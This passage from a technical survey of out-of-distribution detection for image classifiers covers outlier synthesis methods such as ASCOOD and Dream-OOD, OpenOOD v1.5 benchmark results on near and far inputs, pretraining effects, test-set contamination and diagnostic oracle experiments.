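*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (CVPR 2026) uses no generator. Its method, ASCOOD, first appeared in an earlier version, *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), which is the source of the results below. ASCOOD targets two hard cases. In fine-grained detection, the unknown classes differ from the known ones only in small details. In detection with spurious correlations, an irrelevant feature, such as the background, is correlated with the class in the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land, so a classifier may label a picture of water as a water bird even when it contains no bird.

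ASCOOD computes how much each pixel affects the logit of the true class $c$ and adds a multiple of this gradient to the image:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A small step in this direction makes the classifier more confident. A large $\alpha$ also destroys the object, because the pixels that most affect the class change the most. When the background is strongly correlated with the class, ASCOOD changes only the most influential pixels, to leave the background intact. The classifier then learns to give uniform predictions on $x'$, as in outlier exposure. ASCOOD also standardises each feature vector, which fixes its length and limits overconfidence.

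The table gives AUROC because Regmi's FPR95 follows the OpenOOD convention. The Waterbirds and CelebA (a dataset of faces) rows are tests on OOD images that share the spurious features of the ID data. The aircraft and car rows are fine-grained tests.

| ID data | Softmax probability | VOS | NPOS | Best other method | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.2% | 78.7% | 89.0% | 91.9% | 97.5% |
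| CelebA | 82.5% | 82.6% | 82.1% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Aircraft | 80.5% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 86.8% | 89.8% |
| Cars | 87.1% | 86.4% | 56.0% | 88.9% | 91.9% |

The gain is largest on Waterbirds, where the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers, since both show the familiar background without an intact bird. NPOS did far worse than the simple softmax baseline on aircraft and cars. CIDER, a similar method that doesn't use outliers, had an AUROC of only 54% on both, so the classification loss is a more likely cause of NPOS's poor results than the outliers.

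When Regmi subtracted the gradient instead of adding it, AUROC fell from 89.8% to 83.6% on aircraft and from 91.9% to 86.3% on cars. Subtraction also destroys the object, but it makes the classifier less confident, so the outliers are easier to detect. Shuffling the influential pixels gave results similar to subtraction.

ASCOOD assumes that the most influential pixels belong to the object. A classifier that relies on water may have its largest gradients in the water, and the outlier then loses the background as well. The results suggest that this was not a serious problem on Waterbirds, but ASCOOD cannot check for it without the bird's location.

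Regmi also compared ASCOOD with Dream-OOD on ImageNet-100. Average AUROC on plants, textures and varied web images was 94.0% for ASCOOD and 90.4% for Dream-OOD. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, ASCOOD reached 83.9% and Dream-OOD 83.3%. Generating photorealistic outliers thus brought no advantage over altering the training images, though the two methods also differ in their loss and treatment of features.

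### What the generator already knows

Du, Sun and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the ID data and the class names, and Doorenbos and colleagues say that all methods in their comparison use only ID data. This is true of the classifier's training set but not of the whole system, because the diffusion model was trained on 5 billion captioned web images. These very probably include plants, landscapes, textures and house numbers, which are the "unknown" inputs in these tests. VOS with a network trained from scratch uses no such extra data, so comparing it with Dream-OOD tests the method and the extra data together.

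The extra data also explain how these methods could avoid the impossibility theorems, which concern learners that see only ID examples. A generator adds information about what other pictures look like. It determines which outlier densities $q$ are available for the ratio $p/q$, and the method chooses among them.

It is harder to tell how much Stable Diffusion's knowledge from its training data helps. Prompting it for 900 other classes worked worse than all the other prompts, which would be surprising if detectors mainly needed to see other classes. ASCOOD's results also suggest that a generator is not essential. But the 900 classes were not the test classes, and a generator's general knowledge of natural images may keep Dream-OOD's altered prompts from producing mere noise. All the diffusion methods above use published versions of Stable Diffusion, so their experiments cannot separate the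 effect of its training data from that of the sampling method.

One could separate them with a generator that was not trained on the unknown classes. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) describes a suitable diffusion model, which learns to generate images from class labels, written as (1, 0) or (0, 1) when there are two classes. At generation time, the model receives the label (1, 1), which never occurred in training, and produces images between the two classes. Such a model can combine features of the in-distribution classes, but its training includes no images of anything else.

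Methods that rely on a diffusion model are limited in domains where the model had little training data. Liao and colleagues state that BOOD may perform worse on datasets that differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data. Doorenbos and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion cannot produce realistic outliers for medical imaging. Regmi argues that depending on a diffusion model's knowledge limits the use of such methods in highly novel settings. Gao and colleagues report that even in standard tests, all the methods that generate images struggle on textures, because Stable Diffusion rarely produces pictures with similar features. With ImageNet-100 as ID data, NPOS, which samples feature vectors, had an FPR95 of 9.0% on textures, compared with 54.0% for Dream-OOD and 19.5% for GOOD.

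### Generated images that are still in-distribution

A generator may also produce an ordinary member of a known class instead of an outlier. Du, Sun and colleagues inspected sample images and found that vectors halfway between two class names often produced images that were still ID. Adding Gaussian noise to a class name's vector tended to produce either ID images or images far from the class. Gao and colleagues found both problems in Dream-OOD itself, since a small change to the vector can change the image disproportionately.

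An ablation of BOOD shows how much such images can harm detection. When Liao and colleagues decoded the selected features without pushing them across the boundary, average AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 7.8%. When they pushed randomly chosen features across the boundary, the average was 89.8%, and the full method reached 97.4%.

In the ideal case, a few ID images among the outliers would do no harm. If a fraction $c$ of the outliers follow the ID density $p$ and the rest follow $q$, the ratio that determines the ranking becomes

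$$\frac{p}{c\,p+(1-c)\,q}=\frac{1}{c+(1-c)\,q/p}$$

This still increases with $p/q$, so the ranking stays the same, although the contrast shrinks as $c$ grows. At $c=1$ the ratio is constant and the outliers carry no information, so the AUROC should be about 50%. A value of 7.8% means that the classifier learned a difference that usually ranks OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images. It may have learned to separate generated images from real ones, which is possible in all of these experiments because the outliers are generated and the ID images are real.

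The automatic checks in these methods are limited. BOOD uses a classifier to check whether a feature has left its class before generating an image from it, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may misjudge unfamiliar features. Gao and colleagues compare the energies of generated images with those of held-out ID images and find that the difference grows with step size. But GOOD changes some of its images to raise that energy, so high energy does not show that the object has changed. SynOOD also uses a classifier's energy to guide its editing.

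Even a person looking at the pictures may be unsure whether they are outliers. Doorenbos and colleagues present a leopard-print boot and a green clay hamster as successful outliers for the leopard and hamster classes. The boot is clearly not a leopard, but whether a clay hamster belongs to the hamster class depends on how the class is defined. GOOD includes changes of style and domain among its outliers by design. A hen drawn in an unusual style is only a covariate shift, so training on such images as outliers may teach the detector to flag inputs it should accept.

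## Independent benchmark comparisons on near and far inputs

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on networks and OOD data they chose. OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods under common rules. It is not fully independent, because two of its authors helped develop VOS, but neither VOS nor NPOS does well enough in it to suggest favouritism.

### How OpenOOD v1.5 is built

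The benchmark has four sets of ID data, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD test sets:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
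| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that also includes the ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO is smaller, with 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also left out two popular test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because resizing left visible traces that make detection trivial.

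The training outliers come from classes that do not appear in the test sets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes not in Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving the 597 classes of TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes occurred in both the training outliers and the test data, so the detector only had to recognise classes it had already seen.

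Earlier papers often tuned detector settings on the OOD test data. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images. For CIFAR, the OOD validation images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that the test set leaves out. For ImageNet, they come from OpenImage-O, whose remaining images form one of the far-OOD test sets. Tuning therefore favours detecting images like those in the near-OOD group on CIFAR and the far-OOD group on ImageNet.

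On CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and averaged the results. On ImageNet-1K they used a single ResNet-50 per method, mostly with published weights, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

These are the average AUROC values in percent for five methods:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
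|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
| VOS | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| NPOS | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 | 94.49 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

On near-OOD data, VOS performs about the same as the energy score it builds on. The two differ by 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.02 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, well within the variation between runs. NPOS is better than softmax probability on CIFAR-10 but about 2 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 4 points worse on ImageNet-200. On the far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, however, NPOS has the best result of all methods trained without real outliers, and outlier exposure has the worst result in the table.

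The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD performance also varies greatly across datasets and methods. On ImageNet-200 it ranges from 4 points for outlier exposure to 15 for NPOS. On CIFAR-10, softmax probability, energy and VOS do about 3 points worse on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, softmax probability (80.27% near, 77.76% far) and energy (80.91% near, 79.77% far) do better on near-OOD data, while VOS does about equally well on both.

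Scores based on distances between features do show a clear gap between near and far inputs on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 58.69% on near-OOD data and 69.39% on far-OOD data, and CIDER, which uses class prototypes but no outliers, has 73.10% and 80.49%. Nearly all detectors do worse on near inputs in the ImageNet tests, where Zhang and colleagues chose the near sets by measured difficulty, but on CIFAR, where they sorted the sets by content, the result depends on the score.

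### Comparison with the authors' own results

Du and colleagues reported a gain of 2.2 points for VOS over energy on CIFAR-10 with far-OOD data. The gain does not appear in OpenOOD's far-OOD tests, where VOS reaches 90.83% and energy 91.21%, each with a standard deviation of 0.92 points. The test sets and training details differ between the two comparisons, so the gain is at least not robust to such changes.

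The OpenOOD benchmark confirms part of the original result for NPOS. Tao and colleagues found that NPOS improved on VOS by 5.2 points on ImageNet-100, with plants, textures and scenes as OOD data. OpenOOD found a similar improvement of 3.5 points on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. On near-OOD data, which Tao and colleagues did not test, OpenOOD found NPOS 3.1 points worse than VOS. On CIFAR-100, NPOS was 10 points better than VOS in their far-OOD tests but 2.6 points worse in OpenOOD's near-OOD tests.

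Comparing NPOS with CIDER gives a rough idea of what synthesised outliers contribute, since both methods make the classes compact but only NPOS adds outliers. NPOS's near-OOD AUROC is 5.3 points higher than CIDER's on CIFAR-100 but about 1 point lower on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 is 3.8 points higher. The outliers appear to help in some settings, but NPOS still does worse than the softmax probability of an ordinary classifier in two of the three near-OOD tests.

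An ordinary classifier can also come close to the NPOS result on far-OOD data without retraining. On ImageNet-200, the nearest-neighbour score reaches 93.16% on far-OOD data and 81.57% on near-OOD data. ASH, a post-hoc method that removes most of the entries in the feature vector before computing the score, reaches 93.90% and 82.38%. Both are about a point below NPOS on far inputs and 2 to 3 points above it on near ones.

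### How similar the training outliers are to the test images

Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD results in the table, beating softmax probability by 8 points on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training outliers (TIN-597) and one of the two near-OOD test sets (Tiny ImageNet), which contain different classes but both consist of ImageNet photographs. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, outlier exposure beats softmax probability by less than 4 points, and several methods that use no outliers do better.

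The near-OOD figure is the average of two test sets, so it could hide a large difference between them. For example, if outlier exposure did not help with CIFAR-10 images and their AUROC stayed at 80%, an AUROC of 96.6% on Tiny ImageNet would still give the average of 88.3%. This split is hypothetical, but Wang, Ye and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet outliers.

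A shared source does not always help this much. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers and the SSB-hard test images both come from the wider ImageNet collection, yet outlier exposure raises near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points over softmax probability and lowers far-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points. One difference is that the CIFAR benchmarks shrink ImageNet pictures to fit the classifier, which may leave recognisable traces, as with the generated outliers Doorenbos and colleagues studied. OpenOOD's results do not separate this effect from the effect of similarity between the objects shown.

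### Near-OOD progress on ImageNet-1K

These figures date from 2023, as do the newest methods in the comparison. OpenOOD also has an online leaderboard where researchers can submit new results. The best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was then 82.16%, achieved by ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends each picture with distorted copies of itself. AugMix alone raised the AUROC of softmax probability from 76.02% to 77.49%, and ASH alone reached 78.17%, so the combination gained more than the sum of the two separate gains.

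The later papers described in the previous sections show no sign of a sudden advance on near-OOD data. Two 2025 methods still fall short of these 2023 results. SynOOD, although it builds on CLIP, scores below AugMix with ASH on ImageNet-1K, and BootOOD scores slightly below outlier exposure on ImageNet-200.

Zhang and colleagues observe that on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD and far-OOD results tend to improve together, but that near-OOD results improve more slowly. The individual methods show how loose this relation is:

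| Method, ImageNet-1K | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| CIDER | 68.97% | 92.18% |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie outside the subspace that ID features occupy. ASH improved far-OOD detection by more than 10 points and near-OOD detection by 2. The other three improved far-OOD detection by 5 to 7 points but worsened near-OOD detection by 4 to 7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have designed and tested methods mainly on far-OOD data, which would explain why improvements on far inputs so often fail to carry over to near ones.

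### The effect of pretraining

Much larger gains on near-OOD data have come from networks that train on a big collection of other images first. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, list the results next to their own:

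| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.71% |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.55% | 90.10% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% |
| ResNet-50 and vision transformer combined | 91.71% | 96.23% |

The vision transformer was 5 points better at detection than the larger ResNet despite being slightly less accurate, so accuracy does not explain the differences between the networks. All four were pretrained, so architecture also mattered.

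Li, Chen and colleagues raised the figure to 98.3% by changing how a vision transformer is pretrained. Their method, MOOD, hides parts of each picture and trains the network to reconstruct them. The network then learns to classify ImageNet-21K images, and finally to classify the ID images. The detector measures Mahalanobis distance on the resulting features. According to the paper's subtitle, this reconstruction task "is all you need", but the paper's own ablation contradicts that:

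| Training steps | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 42.2% | 62.9% |
| Reconstruction, then ImageNet-21K labels | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Reconstruction, then ID labels | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| All three | 98.3% | 99.4% |

Without the ImageNet-21K labels, the result with CIFAR-100 as ID data fell by almost 15 points. Pretraining with labels but without reconstruction reached 93.5%. Reconstruction therefore helps, but most of the advantage over ordinary networks seems to require labelled images of many other classes.

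The choice of score mattered just as much. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the fully trained MOOD network had an AUROC of 81.1% with the highest softmax probability, 93.5% with energy and 98.3% with Mahalanobis distance. The pretrained network's features therefore contained much information about the unknown classes that its highest softmax probability did not reflect. The softmax result is close to the 80.27% that OpenOOD reports for a small ResNet without pretraining, although OpenOOD's figure also includes Tiny ImageNet.

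Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K face a different task from classifiers trained only on ID data. ImageNet-21K has labelled images of cats, dogs, ships and trucks, so the CIFAR-10 classes were unknown during fine-tuning but not during pretraining. SSB-hard has the same problem because its categories come from ImageNet-21K, so the network may have already learned the supposedly unknown classes with their labels. High scores on these tests are good evidence that pretraining helps to detect classes covered by the pretraining data, but much weaker evidence that it helps to detect objects missing from both the pretraining and fine-tuning data.

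Pretraining on unlabelled or captioned images has had more mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues compared two pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-1K with one of the same size trained on that dataset with labels. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did better than the label-trained model on both near-OOD and far-OOD data when a single classification layer was trained on top. CLIP, used without fine-tuning, did much better than the label-trained model on far-OOD data, but neither was clearly better on near-OOD data.

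Few detectors suited CLIP at the time, and Zhang and colleagues expected better ones to reveal more of its ability. Later CLIP-based detectors, such as NegLabel and SynOOD, still do much worse on near-OOD than far-OOD data.

### ID objects in OOD test sets

A low AUROC may also result from a flawed test set. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who created NINCO, examined the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet and found many pictures of ImageNet-1K objects. Balachandran (2026) reports in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that such pictures made up more than half of some sets. When a detector correctly accepts one of them, the benchmark counts it as an error.

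The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the OOD test images are really ID and get the same distribution of scores as other ID images. AUROC is 50% on those images and $A$ on the rest, so the measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)A+\frac{c}{2}$$

If half of the images are contaminated, even a perfect detector scores only 75%. In this simple case, contamination lowers all scores without changing the ranking of the detectors, but real contamination can also change the ranking. Many of the misplaced pictures probably show a known object in the background or from an odd angle, so a detector that wrongly flags unusual ID pictures is scored as correct when it flags them.

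The formula can also test whether contamination might explain the gap between near and far. On ImageNet-200, the softmax probability detector scores 90.13% on far-OOD data and 83.34% on near-OOD data. If the clean near-OOD images were as easy as the far-OOD ones, 17% of the near-OOD images would have to be ID to explain this drop. NPOS falls from 94.49% to 79.40%, which would require 34%. The true fraction is the same for both detectors, so contamination of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation. Contamination is also unlikely in NINCO, whose images were selected to avoid it. Like much of the earlier literature, OpenOOD still includes Textures among its far-OOD sets.

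### A leaked class and how to detect it

Balachandran found a different error in a test on scanned documents from the Tobacco collection, where the OOD class had been part of the training data. The detector randomly switched off parts of a document classifier, measured how the classifier's features responded, and compared that response with the response for ID documents. With memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance.

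The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of ID data. The detector therefore scored memos as more typical than the average ID document, which the test counted as a failure. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, AUROC rose to 91.1%. The leak had also lowered AUROC for standard scores. Without it, Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7% and the nearest-neighbour score from 63.4% to 92.4%. A reader who saw only the original results would have concluded that near-OOD detection had failed completely.

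Balachandran checks for such leaks without retraining by comparing two AUROCs. The first is that of a linear classifier trained with labels to separate the features of the supposed OOD class from those of the ID data. The second is the higher of the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, which use only ID data. The test flags a possible leak if the first is at least 95% and the second is below 65%.

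The reasoning is that a network separates the classes it trained on, so the linear classifier succeeds, while a detector that includes the class among its ID examples fails. A new class that is merely difficult should also be hard for the linear classifier. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, the detectors could hardly distinguish a new class, posts about Mac hardware, from ID posts, with AUROC between 51% and 60%. The linear classifier reached 88%, so the test correctly did not flag the class.

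Balachandran checked the test on 52 cases built from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, of which 20 had a deliberate leak:

| Type of case | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Leaked class | 18 of 20 |
| Same class, removed from the detector's ID examples | 20 of 20 |
| House numbers or textures as OOD data | 8 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, in either direction | 3 of 4 |

The test detected 90% of the leaks, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 97%, and raised a false alarm in one of 32 clean cases. This interval is probably too narrow, because all 52 cases come from only four trained networks. Both missed leaks involved cats. The false alarm involved a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which is one of OpenOOD's near-OOD tests and the sort of case in which a researcher would most want to rule out a leak.

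The second row of the table suggests a better check, which is to remove the suspected class from the detector's ID examples and refit the detector without changing the network. In the leaked cases, the better of the two scores rose from 25–78% before removal to 81–100% afterwards. Such a jump is strong evidence of a leak, whereas a low AUROC alone could just mean that the class is difficult.

The test is less reliable on the leaked memos that prompted it. With the classifier's ordinary features, it raised an alarm in only two of five runs. It raised an alarm every time only when it used the original detector's measurements.

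Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD image sets, including several from OpenOOD. It raised one alarm, the same false alarm as before for CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. The leak came from an unusual way of building a near-OOD test, which is to label one of the network's own classes as OOD. Standard benchmarks avoid this error by taking their OOD data from other collections. The audit did not cover the ImageNet benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out problems with SSB-hard.

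### One classifier or many

OpenOOD's main results for post-hoc detectors come from ResNets with standard training. It also includes smaller experiments on transformers and on networks trained with data augmentation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The versions differed in data augmentation, training schedule, or whether they were trained on images altered to mislead them. The OOD data were OpenOOD's near and far sets, two sets of digits and clothing, and a group of artificial images. The study does not include VOS, NPOS or outlier exposure.

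In this study, OOD detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, although researchers often assume that a more accurate classifier is also a better detector. Above that level, AUROC tended to fall slightly as accuracy rose. The correlation was only −0.08, so accuracy alone predicts AUROC poorly in this range, but some networks differed greatly. A network trained with AugMix had an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUROC of 89.7%, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. The newer ResNet-50 from the TorchVision software library had a higher accuracy, 80.9%, but an average AUROC of only 74.3%. Krumpl and colleagues attribute such drops to strong regularisation, which compresses the features and makes the largest logits of ID and OOD images more alike.

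They also divided the variation in AUROC among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD data (near, far, digits and clothing, artificial) | 34.2% |
| Particular combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network, averaged over detectors | 9.7% |
| Detector, averaged over networks | 7.1% |

The remainder comes from other interactions and unexplained variation. A general ranking of detectors captures only the last row, the smallest. The pairing of detector and network accounts for three times as much of the variation, and its share rose to 33.4% when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD data. All the detectors perform poorly on near-OOD data, so good and bad pairings differ less there.

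SCALE, a 2024 detector that rescales features, had the best average rank, at 5.15 out of 21. However, SCALE, ASH and ReAct (which clips unusually high features) all did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, on which they were probably developed, and lost much of their advantage on other versions. Detectors that use distances or statistics from several layers varied less.

Some detectors also confuse unknown inputs with difficult known ones. Softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.7%. The nearest-neighbour score achieved 89.1% and 84.0%, respectively. The measured performance of softmax probability therefore depends partly on the classifier's accuracy, and two detectors with the same overall AUROC may raise false alarms on quite different ID images.

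A detector's ranking can also depend on its implementation. In OpenOOD v1.5, GRAM, a detector that examines correlations between features, was among the worst on ImageNet-1K, scoring 61.70% on near-OOD data and 79.71% on far-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues found it among the best, with an average rank of 6.54. They used an implementation that follows the original description of GRAM more closely and includes the intermediate layers. Their OOD data also included easier sets, so the implementation may not explain the whole difference.

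Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the type of network, comparing 22 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet as ID data. They divided the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space, and these groups differ from OpenOOD's. Images of house numbers, for example, are in the middle group for CIFAR but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. They ranked detectors by how many wrong answers each one accepts across all thresholds, instead of by AUROC.

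On the convolutional network, the energy and largest-logit scores did best on near data, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on data further from the training distribution. On the vision transformer, no single family of methods did best on near data. Methods that measure how poorly a subspace of in-distribution features can reconstruct the input did well in all three groups. A detector that ranks well on a ResNet may therefore be a poor choice for a transformer.

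Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detection scores would suit a network from eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of each class to cluster tightly around its mean. They trained a predictor on one convolutional architecture and used it to shortlist about eight scores for another. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the shortlist because it uses only the best score on it, and identifying that score in practice would require OOD data. Random lists of the same length also beat the single score, and the predictor improved on them by 36% to 65%. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet networks, the predictor did no better than a random list.

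Rankings also don't show why a detector misses an input. If the network's features no longer distinguish the unknown classes from the known ones, a different network is needed. If the features still separate them but the score doesn't use that difference, changing the score may be enough, as with MOOD.

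## Diagnostic experiments on why near inputs are missed

Li and colleagues ran diagnostic experiments to find out whether detectors miss inputs because of the features or because of the score. They argue that detectors "answer the wrong questions". A feature-based score measures how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, and a logit-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, although the three are often correlated.

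### Splitting the error with an oracle

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to separate ID from OOD features taken from classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. Balachandran's leak test uses the same technique. The oracle could not serve as a real detector because it needs labelled examples of the OOD data. Its AUROC on held-out images estimates how much of the difference between ID and OOD images the features retain. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between this AUROC and 100% to indistinguishable features.

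They then measured how much the Mahalanobis score loses by using directions that don't help. They computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This selection also uses the OOD data. The improvement over the ordinary score is the error due to irrelevant features. Writing $A$ for AUROC, the total error splits into three parts:

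$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the Mahalanobis score reaches 70%, the same score on selected components 82%, and the oracle 90%. Then 10 of the Mahalanobis score's 30 points of error come from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant features and 8 from other causes.

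The experiment covered ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16). Selecting components raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the transformers, closed almost the whole gap to the oracle. The hardest OOD set was ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate these images from the in-distribution ones.

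The useful components differ from one OOD set to another. With ViT-S/16 features, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant designed to discount uninformative directions using ID data alone, both helped on the ResNets. On the transformers, they either barely improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis score or did worse.

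### Larger networks

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on twelve networks that differed in size and pretraining. The largest was ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still had an error of over 5%. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle on every network, and selecting components for the Mahalanobis score recovered much of the difference.

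They also measured how often logit-based scores accept OOD images. The table gives FPR95 for some of the networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
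| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Larger networks with more pretraining do better, but the best result on ImageNet-OOD still means accepting almost half of the unknown images.

In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of softmax probability rose roughly in line with classification accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, networks of similar accuracy had considerably different AUROCs. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD, but its images come from that collection, so the same doubt applies here as to the MOOD results.

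### How far to trust the oracle

Because the oracle is linear, Li and colleagues go too far in calling its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. Suppose the ID features are spread evenly around a circle and the OOD features lie at its centre. Every linear score then has an AUROC of 50%, but distance from the centre separates the two perfectly. A more flexible oracle might find differences that the linear one misses.

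The oracle's AUROC can also overstate how much the features retain about the unknown classes. The oracle learns to separate two collections of pictures, and it may do this partly by using differences in resolution, compression or framing, not just differences in what the pictures show.

### Dogs among the cats

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to 95% accuracy. With dogs as the near-OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. When they plotted the first two principal components of the features, the dogs almost entirely covered the cats. This fits their argument about the training objective, which never required the network to tell cats from dogs.

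The AUROC alone does not prove that the features have lost the difference, because irrelevant directions can also bring a distance score close to chance. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and the plot shows only two dimensions. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, the density score reached only 58% on data where the best score reached 92%. Training an oracle on these features would show which explanation is right.

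Inputs far from the training data can be missed too. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small early network, to tell cars from trucks. It labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks, with confidence nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

### Uncertainty about the label

Logit-based scores are computed from the features, so any overlap between ID and OOD features affects them too. They also treat uncertainty about the label as evidence that the input is OOD. Suppose a photograph of a desk shows a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all known classes. A good classifier might give them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the softmax score is 0.4. If a piece of striped cloth gets 0.95 for "zebra", the detector ranks the cloth as more in-distribution than the desk. Better training on ID data would not remove the uncertainty about the desk, because all three labels are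 correct.

Many ImageNet-1K pictures contain objects from several classes, and existing human annotations record how many labels apply to each. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these multi-label pictures than about other ID pictures. When the researchers used only the multi-label pictures as ID data, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD fell to around 60%. This resembles Krumpl and colleagues' finding that softmax probability poorly separates OOD images from misclassified ID images.

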